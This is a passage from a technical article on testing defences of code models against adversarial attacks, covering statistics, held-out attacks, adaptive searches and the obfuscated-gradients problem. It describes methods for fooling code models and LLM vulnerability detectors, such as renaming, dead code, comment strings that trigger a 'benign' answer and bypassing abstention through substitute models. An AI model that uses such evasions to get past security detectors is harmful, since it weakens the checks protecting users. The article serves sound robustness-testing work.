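If 32 in 164 problems change outcome and the true gain is 7.3 points, about 280 problems are needed to detect the gain reliably, well above HumanEval's 164. Detecting the half-point difference between altered and ordinary data in Liu and colleagues' averages would take more than 25,000 problems, even if only one in ten changed outcome.

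A model that fails one altered version of a problem will often fail the others, so five versions each of 164 problems do not amount to 820 independent problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such groups made the error estimate on one reading test three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for them by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty. A robust pass rate avoids this issue if it gives each problem a single result.

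### Random answers and lucky training runs

A model that picks its words partly at random can change its answers between runs while its total score barely changes. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a study outside coding, repeated some of its tests. On one set of 18 flawed items, Opus 5 rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in the second, but its verdict changed on 7. A paired test would count those 7 changes even though no defence was involved. The McNemar test allows for such changes, since they should be equally common in both directions, but they make a real effect harder to detect.

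Averaging several answers to each problem reduces this noise. Miller splits the uncertainty in a model's average score into two parts:

variance of the average = [ variance between problems + (average variance of one answer) / K ] / N

N is the number of problems and K is the number of answers per problem. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems, four answers per problem halve the variance compared with one. Unlimited answers would remove only two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of problems.

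Running the model at temperature 0 gives steady answers with less compute, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. At temperature 0, a 51% chance of choosing the right answer becomes 100%, and a 49% chance becomes zero. In another of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature to 0 tripled the variance between questions. Results at temperature 0 can still support a claim about a model that people run at temperature 0.

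Fine-tuning is random as well. A number called the seed determines things such as the order of the training examples, and two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. Several recent studies measured the standard deviation of coding scores across repeated runs:

| Study | What the researchers repeated | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| *To See is Not to Master* (2026) | making the data and fine-tuning three models of about 7 billion parameters, four runs each | 0.3 to 1.5 |
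| *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) | reinforcement learning, three runs | 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion parameters, 0.5 or less at 32 billion |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) | training of a 4-billion-parameter model by AI agents, three runs | 1.7 to 2.0 with one agent, 6.9 with the other |

A McNemar test on one control and one defended model can't distinguish the defence's effect from a lucky training run, because it compares only those two models. Wang applied question-level tests to pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark the tests produced significant differences more often than chance alone would, and on another less often. The tester therefore has to train each arm several times.

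Liu and colleagues checked five seeds, found "only minor variations" and reported results for seed 42. They do not say how large the variations were, and elsewhere in the paper they describe averaging over several seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found no evidence that seed 42 is better or worse than others.

The two CodeLlama rows suggest that the variation may not be minor. The same model, fine-tuned on the same ordinary data, scores 25.4% on altered prompts in one row and 31.3% in the other. Precision may explain some of this gap, but it is 11 times as large as the average advantage of altered data.

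Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to confirm it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model for reasoning in Greek, estimated that it would need about 11 seeds per arm to confirm a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. If the standard deviation between runs were one point, confirming a half-point advantage would take about 60 runs per arm.

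Large effects need far fewer runs. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained its method and a control three times each, and every run of the method beat every control run on each of four measures. The gap was between 7 and 12 times the standard deviation between seeds, which is more persuasive than the complete separation, because two identical arms of three runs would separate completely by chance 10% of the time. With four runs per arm, that would happen only about 3% of the time.

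### What Liu and colleagues' significance tests can support

A study that runs many tests is likely to find a significant result by chance. With 20 independent tests of useless defences, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Holm's correction is a simple safeguard against this. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, counting results as significant until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge* applies Holm's correction to all 40 of its main comparisons.

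Choosing the best of many models causes a similar problem. If 32 training recipes were equally good and luck gave their scores a standard deviation of one point, the best would typically score about two points above the average. The winner needs to be tested again on problems that weren't used to choose it.

Liu and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing because, they argue, all their tests address the same hypothesis. Their most striking result is a p-value of about 2 × 10^-21 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 120 pairs. This test ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether they tend to go in one direction. But each pair consists of a base model and its fine-tuned version, so the result shows that fine-tuning helps and gives no evidence that altered data helps more than ordinary data.

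The 120 pairs are also far from independent. Each of the six base models appears in about 20 pairs, and one that does badly on altered prompts makes the fine-tuned model look better in all of them. All 120 differences went the same way, so the p-value depends only on the number of pairs. Half as many pairs from the same six models would have given a p-value of about 10^-11. With one pair per base model, the smallest possible p-value is 0.03, or 0.06 if the two CodeLlama models are counted as one. The gains are so large that fine-tuning almost certainly helps these models, but the tiny p-value greatly overstates the evidence that it would help others.

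Other tests in the paper do compare training on altered data with training on ordinary data, using relative drop. There is one test for each kind of edit in the test prompts, each with 24 pairs, and all four p-values are below 0.05. The p-value for character-level edits, 3.2 × 10^-10, is impossible because 24 pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below about 10^-7. The test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 3 × 10^-4, so the exponent is probably a misprint. These pairs also overlap, since they appear to combine six base models with four altered training sets, which would use each control score four times.

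The four fairest tests, one for each type of altered training data, use one pair per base model and prompts that mix all the kinds of edit. Their p-values range from 0.09 to 0.56. Liu and colleagues attribute the high p-values to the small number of pairs and point to medium or large effect sizes as evidence of practical benefit. Six pairs are too few to detect a modest benefit, but an effect size calculated from them is just as uncertain as the p-value, and relative drop looks better when the clean score is lower. When the same test instead uses the share of altered problems solved, as in the first table of this section, the p-value for mixed training data is about 0.47. A firmer answer would need more base models, with several training runs for each, because more training sets or kinds of edit would add pairs but little independent evidence.

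## Testing on attacks the defence was not built from

A control arm can show that altered training data caused a gain, but not which attacks the gain extends to. A model that has learned to ignore the dead code one attack tool inserts may still fail on misleading names. To find out, a tester needs held-out attacks and a way of choosing the attacked inputs that doesn't favour the defended model.

### Replaying only past successes

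Testers often save the attacks that fooled the undefended model and replay them against the defended one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial fine-tuning this way in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, which introduced the ALERT attack. They ran ALERT against two small models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on the training data for vulnerability detection, clone detection and identifying a program's author. For each program they kept the first altered copy that fooled the model or, if none did, the one that lowered its confidence most. They fine-tuned the models on these copies together with the original data, then replayed the altered test programs that had fooled the original models. On average, CodeBERT now got 87.59% of them right and GraphCodeBERT 92.32%.

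The original models score 0% on these inputs because the set contains only inputs that the original model got wrong. Any change to the model can therefore only raise the score or leave it at 0%.

The same false gain appears when a test keeps only the prompts a model has failed. If a model fails at random half the time, its score on those prompts would rise from 0% to about 50% on a retest, even without a defence.

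CodeBERT always gives the same answer to the same input, so rerunning it unchanged on these attacks would still score 0%. But almost any further training changes some of a model's answers. The wrong answers caused by successful attacks are probably among the easiest to reverse, because ALERT stops as soon as the answer flips, which can leave the model only just wrong.

Two of the three tasks also have only two answers, so a model that guessed would get about half of the saved attacks right. Yang and colleagues replayed successful attacks from a version of MHM that used the same pool of candidate names as ALERT. CodeBERT got 67.89% of those right and GraphCodeBERT 75.93%, but in clone detection GraphCodeBERT got only 48.28%, about what guessing would give. On ALERT's own examples, both models scored at least 87% on every task. Fine-tuning therefore probably helped them cope with ALERT's renamings,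 but without a control arm it is unclear how much of the rise came from the adversarial examples.

To avoid this bias, a tester can save every attacked input, including those on which the attack failed. If a retrained model fixes 50 of 100 old failures but gets 50 of 100 previously correct answers wrong, it is no more robust than before. Alternatively, the tester can build the attacks against a third model, so that neither of the models being compared affects which inputs enter the set.

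### A grid of training edits and test edits

Even a fair replay of renaming attacks gives no information about dead code. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, devised a procedure to measure whether the benefit of training on one type of edit extends to others:

1. Train a detector on ordinary code and score it on ordinary test code. This score is the baseline.
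2. Apply one type of edit to all the test code and score the same detector again.
3. Apply that type of edit to all the training code, train a new detector, and score it on the edited test code from step 2.
4. Score the new detector on test code edited with each of the other types in turn.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every type of edit, then average the falls from the baseline separately for steps 2, 3 and 4.

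They ran this on six small detectors, using 11 types of edit and two datasets. The edits included renaming a function or its parameters, reordering the parameters, inserting comments or dead code, and moving a function's body into a separate function. The eleventh type applied one of the other ten at random to each function. With 11 types, step 4 produces 110 scores for each detector on each dataset.

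The table shows the average results. The CodeXGLUE column uses accuracy, and the VulDeePecker column uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| | CodeXGLUE | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with ordinary training data | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Loss when training and test edits match | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Loss when training and test edits differ | 3.2 points | 5.9 points |
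| Share of the loss restored when edits match | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Further fall when edits differ | 30.2% | 77.5% |

The percentages are shares of the loss in the first row:

share restored = (loss with ordinary training − loss with edited training) / loss with ordinary training

A negative share means that accuracy fell further. The 30.2% means that the loss in accuracy grew by about a third, from 2.5 to 3.2 points, not that accuracy fell by 30 points.

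The CodeXGLUE percentages are averages of the six detectors' own percentages, so a detector with a tiny loss counts as much as one with a large loss. The same method would explain why the VulDeePecker figure is so high. CoTexT's loss there more than tripled, from 0.6 points to 2.0. Calculating the further fall from the average losses gives 37%, about half the published figure. On VulDeePecker, GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa lost slightly less with mismatched training than with ordinary training, whereas on CodeXGLUE mismatched training made all six detectors worse. The results are good evidence that training on one type of edit gives no general protection, but weaker evidence that it does much harm.

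An invented grid for a single detector shows how to read such results. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Training data | Unedited tests | Renamed parameters | Renamed function | Dead code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66 | 60 | 61 | 56 |
| Renamed parameters | 65 | 65 | 64 | 55 |
| Renamed function | 66 | 63 | 65 | 56 |
| Dead code | 64 | 59 | 60 | 64 |

The top row shows how much each edit hurts the undefended detector. The average loss is 7 points from the baseline of 66. On the diagonal, where the training and test edits match, the scores are 65, 65 and 64. The average loss there is only 1.3 points, so matched training recovers 81% of the 7 points.

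In the other six cells of the edited rows and columns, where the training and test edits differ, the average loss is 6.5 points. Mismatched training therefore seems to restore 7%, but only because of the two cells that pair one kind of renaming with the other. In the four cells that pair a renaming with dead code, accuracy is the same as in the top row or one point lower.

The "unedited tests" column isn't part of Risse and Böhme's procedure, but it helps explain low scores elsewhere. The detector trained on dead code loses 2 points on unedited code, so its scores of 59 and 60 on renamed code may reflect a general loss of accuracy rather than a new weakness to renaming. The same could be true of some of the further drops in score that Risse and Böhme found, since they fine-tuned their retrained detectors only on edited code.

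### Choosing attacks that differ in kind

Two attacks can be called different things and still be nearly the same test. Risse and Böhme describe earlier studies that trained on one renaming method and tested on another, such as names chosen with gradients and names chosen at random. Those studies found improved robustness, but showed only that it carried over from one way of choosing names to another. Testing EP-Shield against RNNS has the same limitation, because RNNS is also a renaming attack.

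A tester can check whether two attacks are of the same kind by asking whether one simple cleaning rule would undo both. Replacing every variable name with a neutral one would undo ALERT, MHM and RNNS, so the three are one kind of attack even though they search differently. That rule would not remove inserted dead code, so dead-code insertion is a different kind. Deleting comments would undo both an inserted remark and a block of other code pasted in as a comment, so a tester shouldn't train on one and count the other as a new kind of attack.

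The held-out attack also has to lower the undefended model's accuracy, or there is nothing for the defence to fix. Inserting whitespace lowered the accuracy of Risse and Böhme's detectors by less than one point on average. Adding an extra function and a call to it lowered accuracy by between 1.8 and 18.1 points, depending on the detector, so a defence has much more lost accuracy to recover.

Most defences train on a mixture of edits, and a tester can adapt the grid to them by leaving one kind out of training at a time. CodeFort's training and test edits both came from ReCode, for example, so training a version without dead code would show whether its large gain on dead code depends on having seen examples. The developer should keep at least one kind of attack for a single final test. If they adjust the defence after seeing the result, that attack is no longer held out.

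It also helps to hold out some edits that change the right answer, because a detector that learned to ignore every edit would pass all the tests so far. Risse and Böhme collected about 13,100 functions labelled as vulnerable, and the later version of each in which the developers had fixed the flaw. A detector that gave both versions the same answer would score 50%. With ordinary training data, the six detectors averaged 43.4%, compared with 65.7% on the standard test. Some of the labels are wrong (the researchers confirmed a flaw in only 68 of the 100 "vulnerable" functions they checked), but such errors would push scores towards 50%, not below it. They didn't run this test on the detectors they had trained on edited code, so we don't know whether that training made the problem better or worse.

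### STRIKE and fixed sets of successful attacks

More recent studies have also tested defences across attacks. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced STRIKE, an attack that uses a language model to insert plausible dead code, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder statements. If the target model still gives the right answer, STRIKE renames variables and functions. The study compared fine-tuning on STRIKE's examples with fine-tuning on examples from other attacks, including ALERT and CODA. CODA changes both structure and names using material from other programs.

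For each task, the researchers split the test data into two parts. They ran each attack on one part to make extra training examples, then on the other, keeping the successful attacks as fixed test sets. The three models (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5) are small by current standards.

On the set that STRIKE produced for vulnerability detection, average accuracy was:

| Fine-tuned on examples from | Accuracy |
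|---|---|
| STRIKE | 68.62% |
| CODA | 55.36% |
| ALERT | 50.84% |

The models trained on ALERT's renamings did about as well as guessing. This fits Risse and Böhme's results, since ALERT makes no structural edits. The STRIKE-trained models had already seen the same kind of attack. Testing them on ALERT's examples wouldn't reverse the experiment, because they had already seen renamed identifiers in STRIKE's examples.

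Duan and colleagues state that their method measures performance on these fixed subsets "rather than robustness over the full original test distribution". The sets contain only successful attacks, so they have the same bias as the ALERT test. If the researchers attacked the models before fine-tuning, as seems likely, the undefended models would score zero on every set. Comparing the fine-tuned models with each other is more informative, because they were all tested on the same inputs and none of them affected which inputs were selected.

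The same study's results for clone detection are more encouraging. Models fine-tuned on two other renaming attacks, ITGen and BeamAttack, scored 77.69% and 75.06% on STRIKE's set, well above guessing. Some of the benefit may have carried over from renaming to STRIKE's mixture of edits. But the study didn't test models given the same amount of extra training on ordinary code, and that training might also have reversed many of the old failures.

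### New renamings after fine-tuning for code search

Testing on a fixed set can give misleading results even when the kind of edit stays the same. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, attacked models that turn queries and code snippets into lists of numbers and rank the snippets by their similarity to the query. The attack renames identifiers in an irrelevant snippet to raise its similarity to a chosen query. On CodeT5+, a model with 110 million parameters, correct snippets had an average similarity of 54 and irrelevant ones 21. The attack raised the similarity of irrelevant snippets by about 39 points, enough to rank many of them above the correct answer.

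The altered snippets also affected much larger models. When models had to pick a matching Python function from a set of candidates, altering two of the wrong candidates reduced GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 96% to 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 95% to 79%.

They then fine-tuned two versions of CodeT5+. One learned to separate queries from adversarial snippets, and the other also received batches of ordinary search data. The first three rows of the table show the average rise in similarity that an attack caused. The last row shows the mean reciprocal rank on unaltered code, multiplied by 100.

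| | Original model | Adversarial and ordinary data | Adversarial data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks, built on the original CodeT5+ | 39.90 | 4.00 | −22.70 |
| Saved attacks, built on another model, OASIS | 22.25 | 4.42 | −15.70 |
| New attacks, built on the model under test | 39.90 | 34.70 | 7.14 |
| Clean search score | 72.4 | 72.3 | 34.1 |

(For the original model, the first and third rows describe the same attack.)

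The version with mixed data protected much better against the saved attacks than against new ones. It removed 80% to 90% of the saved attacks' effect and barely reduced performance on ordinary searches. But when the researchers ran the same renaming method on the fine-tuned model, similarity still rose by 34.70, only 13% less than before. The test snippets weren't in the training data, so the model's resistance to the saved attacks did extend to new code. However, it had learned to resist the renamings that work against the old model, and running the method again produced different ones.

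Training on adversarial data alone gave much better protection against new attacks but halved the search score. Wang and colleagues conclude that standard adversarial fine-tuning is an insufficient defence. They measured the fine-tuned models' resistance by similarity rather than search rankings, so the results don't show how often an altered snippet would still displace the right one.

### Resisting every attack at once

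An attacker who can choose between several kinds of edit needs only one that works. Averaging the success rates of different attacks can hide this. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, therefore proposed a joint measure called complete resistance:

complete resistance = (flaws the detector still reports under every attack) / (flaws it reports in unaltered code)

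They tested six detectors on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. Their attack uses a gradient search to find a string of characters that makes a detector answer "benign", then puts the string in one of five places: an identifier, a comment, the name of an unused macro (a shorthand that the compiler expands), an `#ifdef` block that the compiler skips, or a dead branch. For each place, a single string serves for all the functions. The table compares two detectors under strings that the researchers built on another model:

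| Attack success rate | StarCoder2-15B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 1.31% | 10.62% |
| Comment | 4.00% | 18.34% |
| `#ifdef` block | 0.18% | 28.14% |
| Macro name | 86.83% | 21.57% |
| Dead branch | 1.58% | 17.58% |
| Average of the five | 19% | 19% |
| Complete resistance | 12.28% | 55.96% |

GPT-5-mini and StarCoder2 have the same average, but GPT-5-mini's complete resistance is more than four times as high. StarCoder2 withstands four of the attacks almost perfectly, but an attacker can use the macro name instead. The other four detectors have a complete resistance of 13% or less.

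Complete resistance can't be calculated from the separate success rates, so the tester needs the result of every attack on every function. GPT-5-mini's five rates are consistent with a complete resistance anywhere between 4% and 72%, depending on whether the attacks succeed on the same functions or on different ones. Adding another attack can lower the figure but never raise it, so two detectors are comparable only if they faced the same attacks. Reporting false alarms is also important, because a detector that called every function vulnerable would have a complete resistance of 100%. GPT-5-mini flagged 54% of harmless functions.

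Sun and colleagues also used the measure to test adversarial fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of all five attacks, then searched for new strings against the fine-tuned model:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 43.49% | 89.56% |
| Comment | 42.01% | 0.16% |
| `#ifdef` block | 99.03% | 0.00% |
| Macro name | 65.46% | 16.91% |
| Dead branch | 86.66% | 68.20% |
| Average attack success rate | 67% | 35% |
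| Complete resistance | 0.13% | 3.88% |
| Flaws reported in unaltered code | 31.04% | 24.72% |

After fine-tuning, the attacks' average success rate fell by almost half, but the share of flaws that the model still reported under all five attacks barely rose. The original model reported 1,552 flaws in unaltered code and still reported 2 of them under all five attacks. The fine-tuned model reported 1,236 and still reported 48. Fine-tuning made the identifier attack twice as successful, even though the training data included that attack.

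A poor search may partly explain the very low rates for comments and `#ifdef` blocks. On another detector, CodeAstra, a new search for an `#ifdef` string succeeded on 16.62% of functions, while a string taken from a different model succeeded on 42.59%. A tester should try both kinds of string and count a function as broken if either works, which could only lower the 3.88%.

### When a gain carries over

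Some protection extends to attacks outside the training data. In one version of their experiment, Risse and Böhme gave each training function a random edit from every type except one, then tested on the type they had left out. All six detectors regained some of the lost accuracy, though less than when they were trained on the test edit itself. Risse and Böhme had expected a partial recovery because some of their edits resemble each other. For example, a detector trained on code with inserted comments is partly prepared for code pasted in as a comment.

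Duan and colleagues' results for code summarisation show the same thing within a single kind of edit. ALERT and BeamAttack both rename identifiers, and the researchers tested models trained on each attack against both. The scores are BLEU, averaged over three models:

| Fine-tuned on examples from | BeamAttack's test set | ALERT's test set | STRIKE's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | 12.96 | 13.56 | 10.48 |
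| ALERT | 13.66 | 12.93 | 10.44 |

On each renaming set, the models trained on the other renaming attack scored slightly higher than those trained on the matching one. The differences are less than one point and may be due to chance, but they give no sign that changing the renaming method weakened the defence. Both groups scored lower on STRIKE's set, which adds structural edits, although that set may also be harder for other reasons.

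In most of these cases, the training and test edits interfere with the same cue. A model that has seen many misleading names can learn to rely less on names, which helps regardless of which program chose them. But seeing misleading names does not teach it that code after `if 1 > 2` never runs. A broad mixture of training edits helps partly because it is more likely to include an edit similar to the next attack.

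But a shared cue isn't enough when the attacker can search for new examples against the defended model. The code-search model was trained on renamed snippets and resisted saved renamings, but new renamings worked almost as well as they had before training. The Llama detector became easier to fool with identifier attacks after training on them. The successful transfers between renaming attacks were all measured on saved examples, so they show protection against other tools' existing output. They don't show what those tools would find if run against the defended model.

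## Attacking the defended model afresh

Running the attack again on the defended model avoids the problem of stale inputs. If the new attack also fails, the model may have few failures left, or the defence may have made them harder for this search to find, in which case an attacker with a better search will still succeed.

### What a search can miss

For a function x, write A(x) for the set of altered versions that the threat model permits. The figure a tester would like to know is:

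true ASR = share of functions x for which at least one version in A(x) makes the model fail

The true ASR is usually impossible to calculate because A(x) is too large. With 300 candidate names for each of five variables, it contains more than two trillion versions. A search tries a few hundred or a few thousand of them, using the model's response to each to choose the next. If the altered inputs are valid and the failures are not random, the measured ASR can be lower than the true ASR but never higher. A defence that removes failures makes the model more robust, but a defence can also lower the measured ASR just by making the model's responses less useful for finding failures.

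Research on image classifiers provides the best-known examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them depended on hidden gradients, meaning that the slopes an attacker follows were missing, wrong or useless. There were three causes:

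- a step with no usable slope, such as some ways of cleaning the image
- random changes to the image or the network, which give a different slope each time
- a long chain of calculations, through which the slope shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control

None of these removes the images that fool the classifier, and each has a remedy. For a cleaning step g in front of a classifier f, the attacker runs the image through the real g, but calculates the slope as if g had changed nothing:

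slope of f(g(x)) at x ≈ slope of f at g(x)

The approximation works because a cleaned image looks much like the original. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the slope over many random draws. If the defence is a long chain of steps, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the search doesn't have to follow the slope through the chain.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. One defence, which cleaned each image before classifying it, fell to 0% accuracy. However, a classifier trained on fresh attacks throughout, which did not hide its gradients, still got 47% of images right. Running some kind of adaptive test does not guarantee that a defence is robust. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that a 2020 study broke thirteen more defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

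### How defences for code models can mislead a search

Many attacks on code models use the model's answers or confidence scores instead of gradients, but a defence can spoil those too.

Suppose a cleaning step replaces any variable name that looks odd. If a search proposes random names, this step will replace almost all of them before they reach the model, so the model's confidence hardly changes. The search then runs out of queries without identifying which variables matter. An adapted search would try only names that the cleaning step doesn't replace. EP-Shield still needs to be tested with a search like this.

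A flat response can mean that the defence works, rather than that it is hiding a weakness. If the cleaning step gives every variable a neutral name, all renamed versions of a program reach the model as the same text, so renaming attacks fail. To tell the two cases apart, the tester should check whether different inputs still reach the model as different text.

Random outputs also make it harder for the search to identify the most harmful changes. Suppose a model's completions pass the tests 90% of the time after one renaming and 60% of the time after a more harmful one. If the search runs each renaming once, the first will pass and the second fail only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4). With ten runs of each, the more harmful renaming has fewer passes about 92% of the time, but the search needs ten times as many queries. If the threat model limits queries, the need for more of them is real protection,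 and the developer should describe it as such. Otherwise, a fair test has to allow the search those extra queries.

Abstention can hide a search's progress. A search often lowers the model's confidence in the right answer gradually until the model switches to a wrong one. A system that abstains when confidence is low will abstain throughout the middle of the search, so the attacker can't see whether the last edit helped. They may be able to run the search on a copy of the model without the abstention step, continue until the copy gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and then submit that input to the full system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a similar method for transfer attacks. The attacker builds inputs that a substitute model gets wrong with high confidence, and the undefended version of the same model is a good first substitute.

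Some services return an answer without confidence scores. This stops any search that needs the scores, but a search that uses only the answers can still work, usually with many more queries.

### Replay, rerun and adapt

The figures in this table are invented. They describe 100 functions that a model handles correctly when they are unedited, both before and after its developer adds a defence.

| Test | ASR |
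|---|---|
| Search run on the undefended model | 60% |
| Same inputs replayed on the defended model | 15% |
| Search rerun on the defended model | 40% |
| Search adapted to the defence and run on the defended model | 55% |

A developer who only replayed the old inputs would report a gain of 45 percentage points. Rerunning the search reduces the gain to 20 points, because the search finds new inputs to replace many that stopped working. The code-search model that resisted saved renamings but not new ones had this weakness. Adapting the search reduces the gain to 5 points, because the other 15 came from the defence interfering with the search.

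If the undefended model's true ASR is 60%, the defence's true gain is at most 5 points, because the adapted search has already found failures on 55 functions and a better search could only add to them.

But the 60% is also a minimum. It is probably closer to the true figure than the first results on a new defence, because researchers usually develop attacks on undefended models. The tester should still put the same extra effort into attacking the undefended model. If the adapted search broke 68 of its functions, the defence's gain would be 13 points.

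A gain of 5 points on 100 functions could easily be due to chance. For example, if 12 functions failed only without the defence and 7 failed only with it, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.36.

The tester should also combine the attacks function by function, because an attacker can try all of them. Suppose that 4 of the 15 functions broken by the replayed inputs survived the adapted search. The attacker could then break 59 functions, and the gain would shrink to one point. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends scoring every item by its worst result:

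worst-case ASR = (functions that at least one attack breaks) / (functions attacked)

Sun and colleagues' complete resistance applies the same idea to different kinds of edit. Here it also covers different ways of searching for the same kind of edit. The tester has to run the same attacks on the undefended model and recheck each success, because every additional attack is another chance for a random failure.

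### Signs that the attack is at fault

A tester can't prove that no better attack exists, but some results show that the current attack is not working properly. Most of the following checks come from *Obfuscated Gradients* and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and are adapted here to code.

| Check | Result that points to a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| Try random edits with the same number of queries | Random edits break functions that the search does not |
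| Increase the budget | The ASR falls, or is still rising at the largest budget |
| Lift the limits on editing | The ASR stays well below 100% |
| Give the attacker more access | The ASR falls |
| Switch off the defence's randomness | The attack still fails |
| Attack a model with a known weakness | The attack fails there too |

For images, *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests at least 100,000 random samples. That many queries to a large language model would be expensive, but random sampling with the same number of queries as the search costs no more than the search did.

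The tester should check how the attack success rate (ASR) changes with the query budget. A larger budget should never reduce the ASR, since the attacker could ignore the extra queries, and doubling the budget should eventually make little difference. If the ASR is 30% after 500 queries and 38% after 1,000, the attack is still finding new failures, so both figures are too low. When the threat model sets a strict query limit, the tester can report the ASR at that limit, but shouldn't treat it as an estimate of how many failures exist.

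With the limits lifted, an attack on an image model is guaranteed to be able to succeed, because an attacker who may change every pixel can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Code attacks have no such guarantee if the edits must preserve meaning, because a perfect model would resist any number of them. For this check, the tester therefore also has to drop the rule that the program's behaviour must stay the same. If the attacker wants a vulnerability detector to answer "safe", for example, they may replace the whole function with harmless code. If the ASR stays at 80% even then, the testing software is probably inserting the edits incorrectly or misreading the answers. The tester should leave this check's successes out of the results because they don't measure the defence.

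More access, like a larger budget, should help an attacker, because someone with the model's weights can do everything that someone with only its answers can. If a transfer attack or a search based on answers succeeds where a gradient search fails, the gradient search needs improvement. Sun and colleagues' results for the detector CodeAstra suggest a similar problem, since a string borrowed from another model worked much better than one found by a new search.

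The last check matters most for a new attack, which may fail because it doesn't work on any model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also suggests removing the defence but keeping any other changes that came with it. If the attack still fails, one of those changes may be stopping it. For a code model, this could be a new prompt format that the attack software doesn't handle.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls its checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and says testers need to think about how each defence might fail.

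### Random names against carefully chosen ones

The comparison with random edits is especially useful for code, because some well-known attacks are fairly weak. Du, Wen and colleagues ran five attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, all small models by current standards, in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023). They attacked only examples that the model had got right. Averaged over three tasks, MHM and WIR-Random, which both draw replacement names at random, succeeded 57.8% and 38.8% of the time. ALERT, which uses names that a language model predicts from the surrounding code, succeeded only 20.3% of the time.

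The results for vulnerability detection show how much the choice of attack can affect a conclusion:

| Attack | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 57.12% | 29.68% | 25.09% |
| ACCENT | 31.10% | 24.95% | 35.07% |
| StyleTransfer | 21.97% | 9.04% | 25.58% |
| WIR-Random | 18.17% | 13.11% | 22.23% |
| ALERT | 4.23% | 4.75% | 17.28% |

ACCENT replaces variable names with names of similar meaning, and StyleTransfer changes the code's structure. CodeBERT is the most robust of the three models against ALERT and PLBART the least, but the order is reversed against MHM. If these were three versions of one model with different defences, a developer who tested only with ALERT would choose the version that MHM breaks most often.

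MHM and WIR-Random both use the model's output to decide where to make changes or which ones to keep. They also have a wider choice of names than ALERT. A lack of queries doesn't explain ALERT's low score, because ALERT averaged 1,946 queries per example, compared with 1,614 for MHM and 213 for WIR-Random.

Du and colleagues also found that code with random names was further from the original, so many of MHM's successes might not count if a person reads the code. In that case, ALERT's result is more relevant, though it is still a minimum for the model's vulnerability.

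Unguided attacks can also do well. *Assessing and Improving Syntactic Adversarial Robustness of Pre-trained Models for Code Translation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of code models in which random attacks beat carefully designed ones from natural-language research in most cases. A low attack success rate from one well-known attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when no defence interferes with the attack's search.

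### Trying every permitted version

If the threat model is small enough, the tester can do without a search. Yang and colleagues tested models that translate programs between Java and Python, using four kinds of edit:

- exchanging `for` and `while` loops
- rewriting expressions, such as `a += b` as `a = a + b`
- swapping the branches of an `if` statement and reversing its condition
- reordering the two sides of a comparison

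Each kind of alteration is either applied or not, so a program has at most 15 altered versions. The attack tries them until a translation fails a unit test. It doesn't use confidence scores, so a defence can't mislead the search by distorting them. The set of versions doesn't depend on the model, so a replay and a rerun are the same test.

This attack was often stronger than ALERT. CodeT5 correctly translated 76% of 200 unedited Java programs into Python. Its success rate fell to 68.5% under ALERT's renamings, and to 60% when the attacker could use any combination of the four edits.

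The defence combined training on altered examples with training on small, deliberately harmful changes to the model's internal representation of the input. On average over ten models, the share of Java programs for which no altered version caused a failure rose from 41.7% to 59.1%. The gap between clean and attacked performance fell from about 17 points to about 3. The attack tried every one of these altered versions, so a better search could not find more failures among them.

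The result covers only a narrow threat model. If a program had several places where an edit would fit, the attack picked one at random, so many similar versions went untested. The defended models were also trained on the same four kinds of edit that the attack used. Comparing them with the original models doesn't separate the effect of the altered examples from that of extra training.

### Training against one edit and attacking with five

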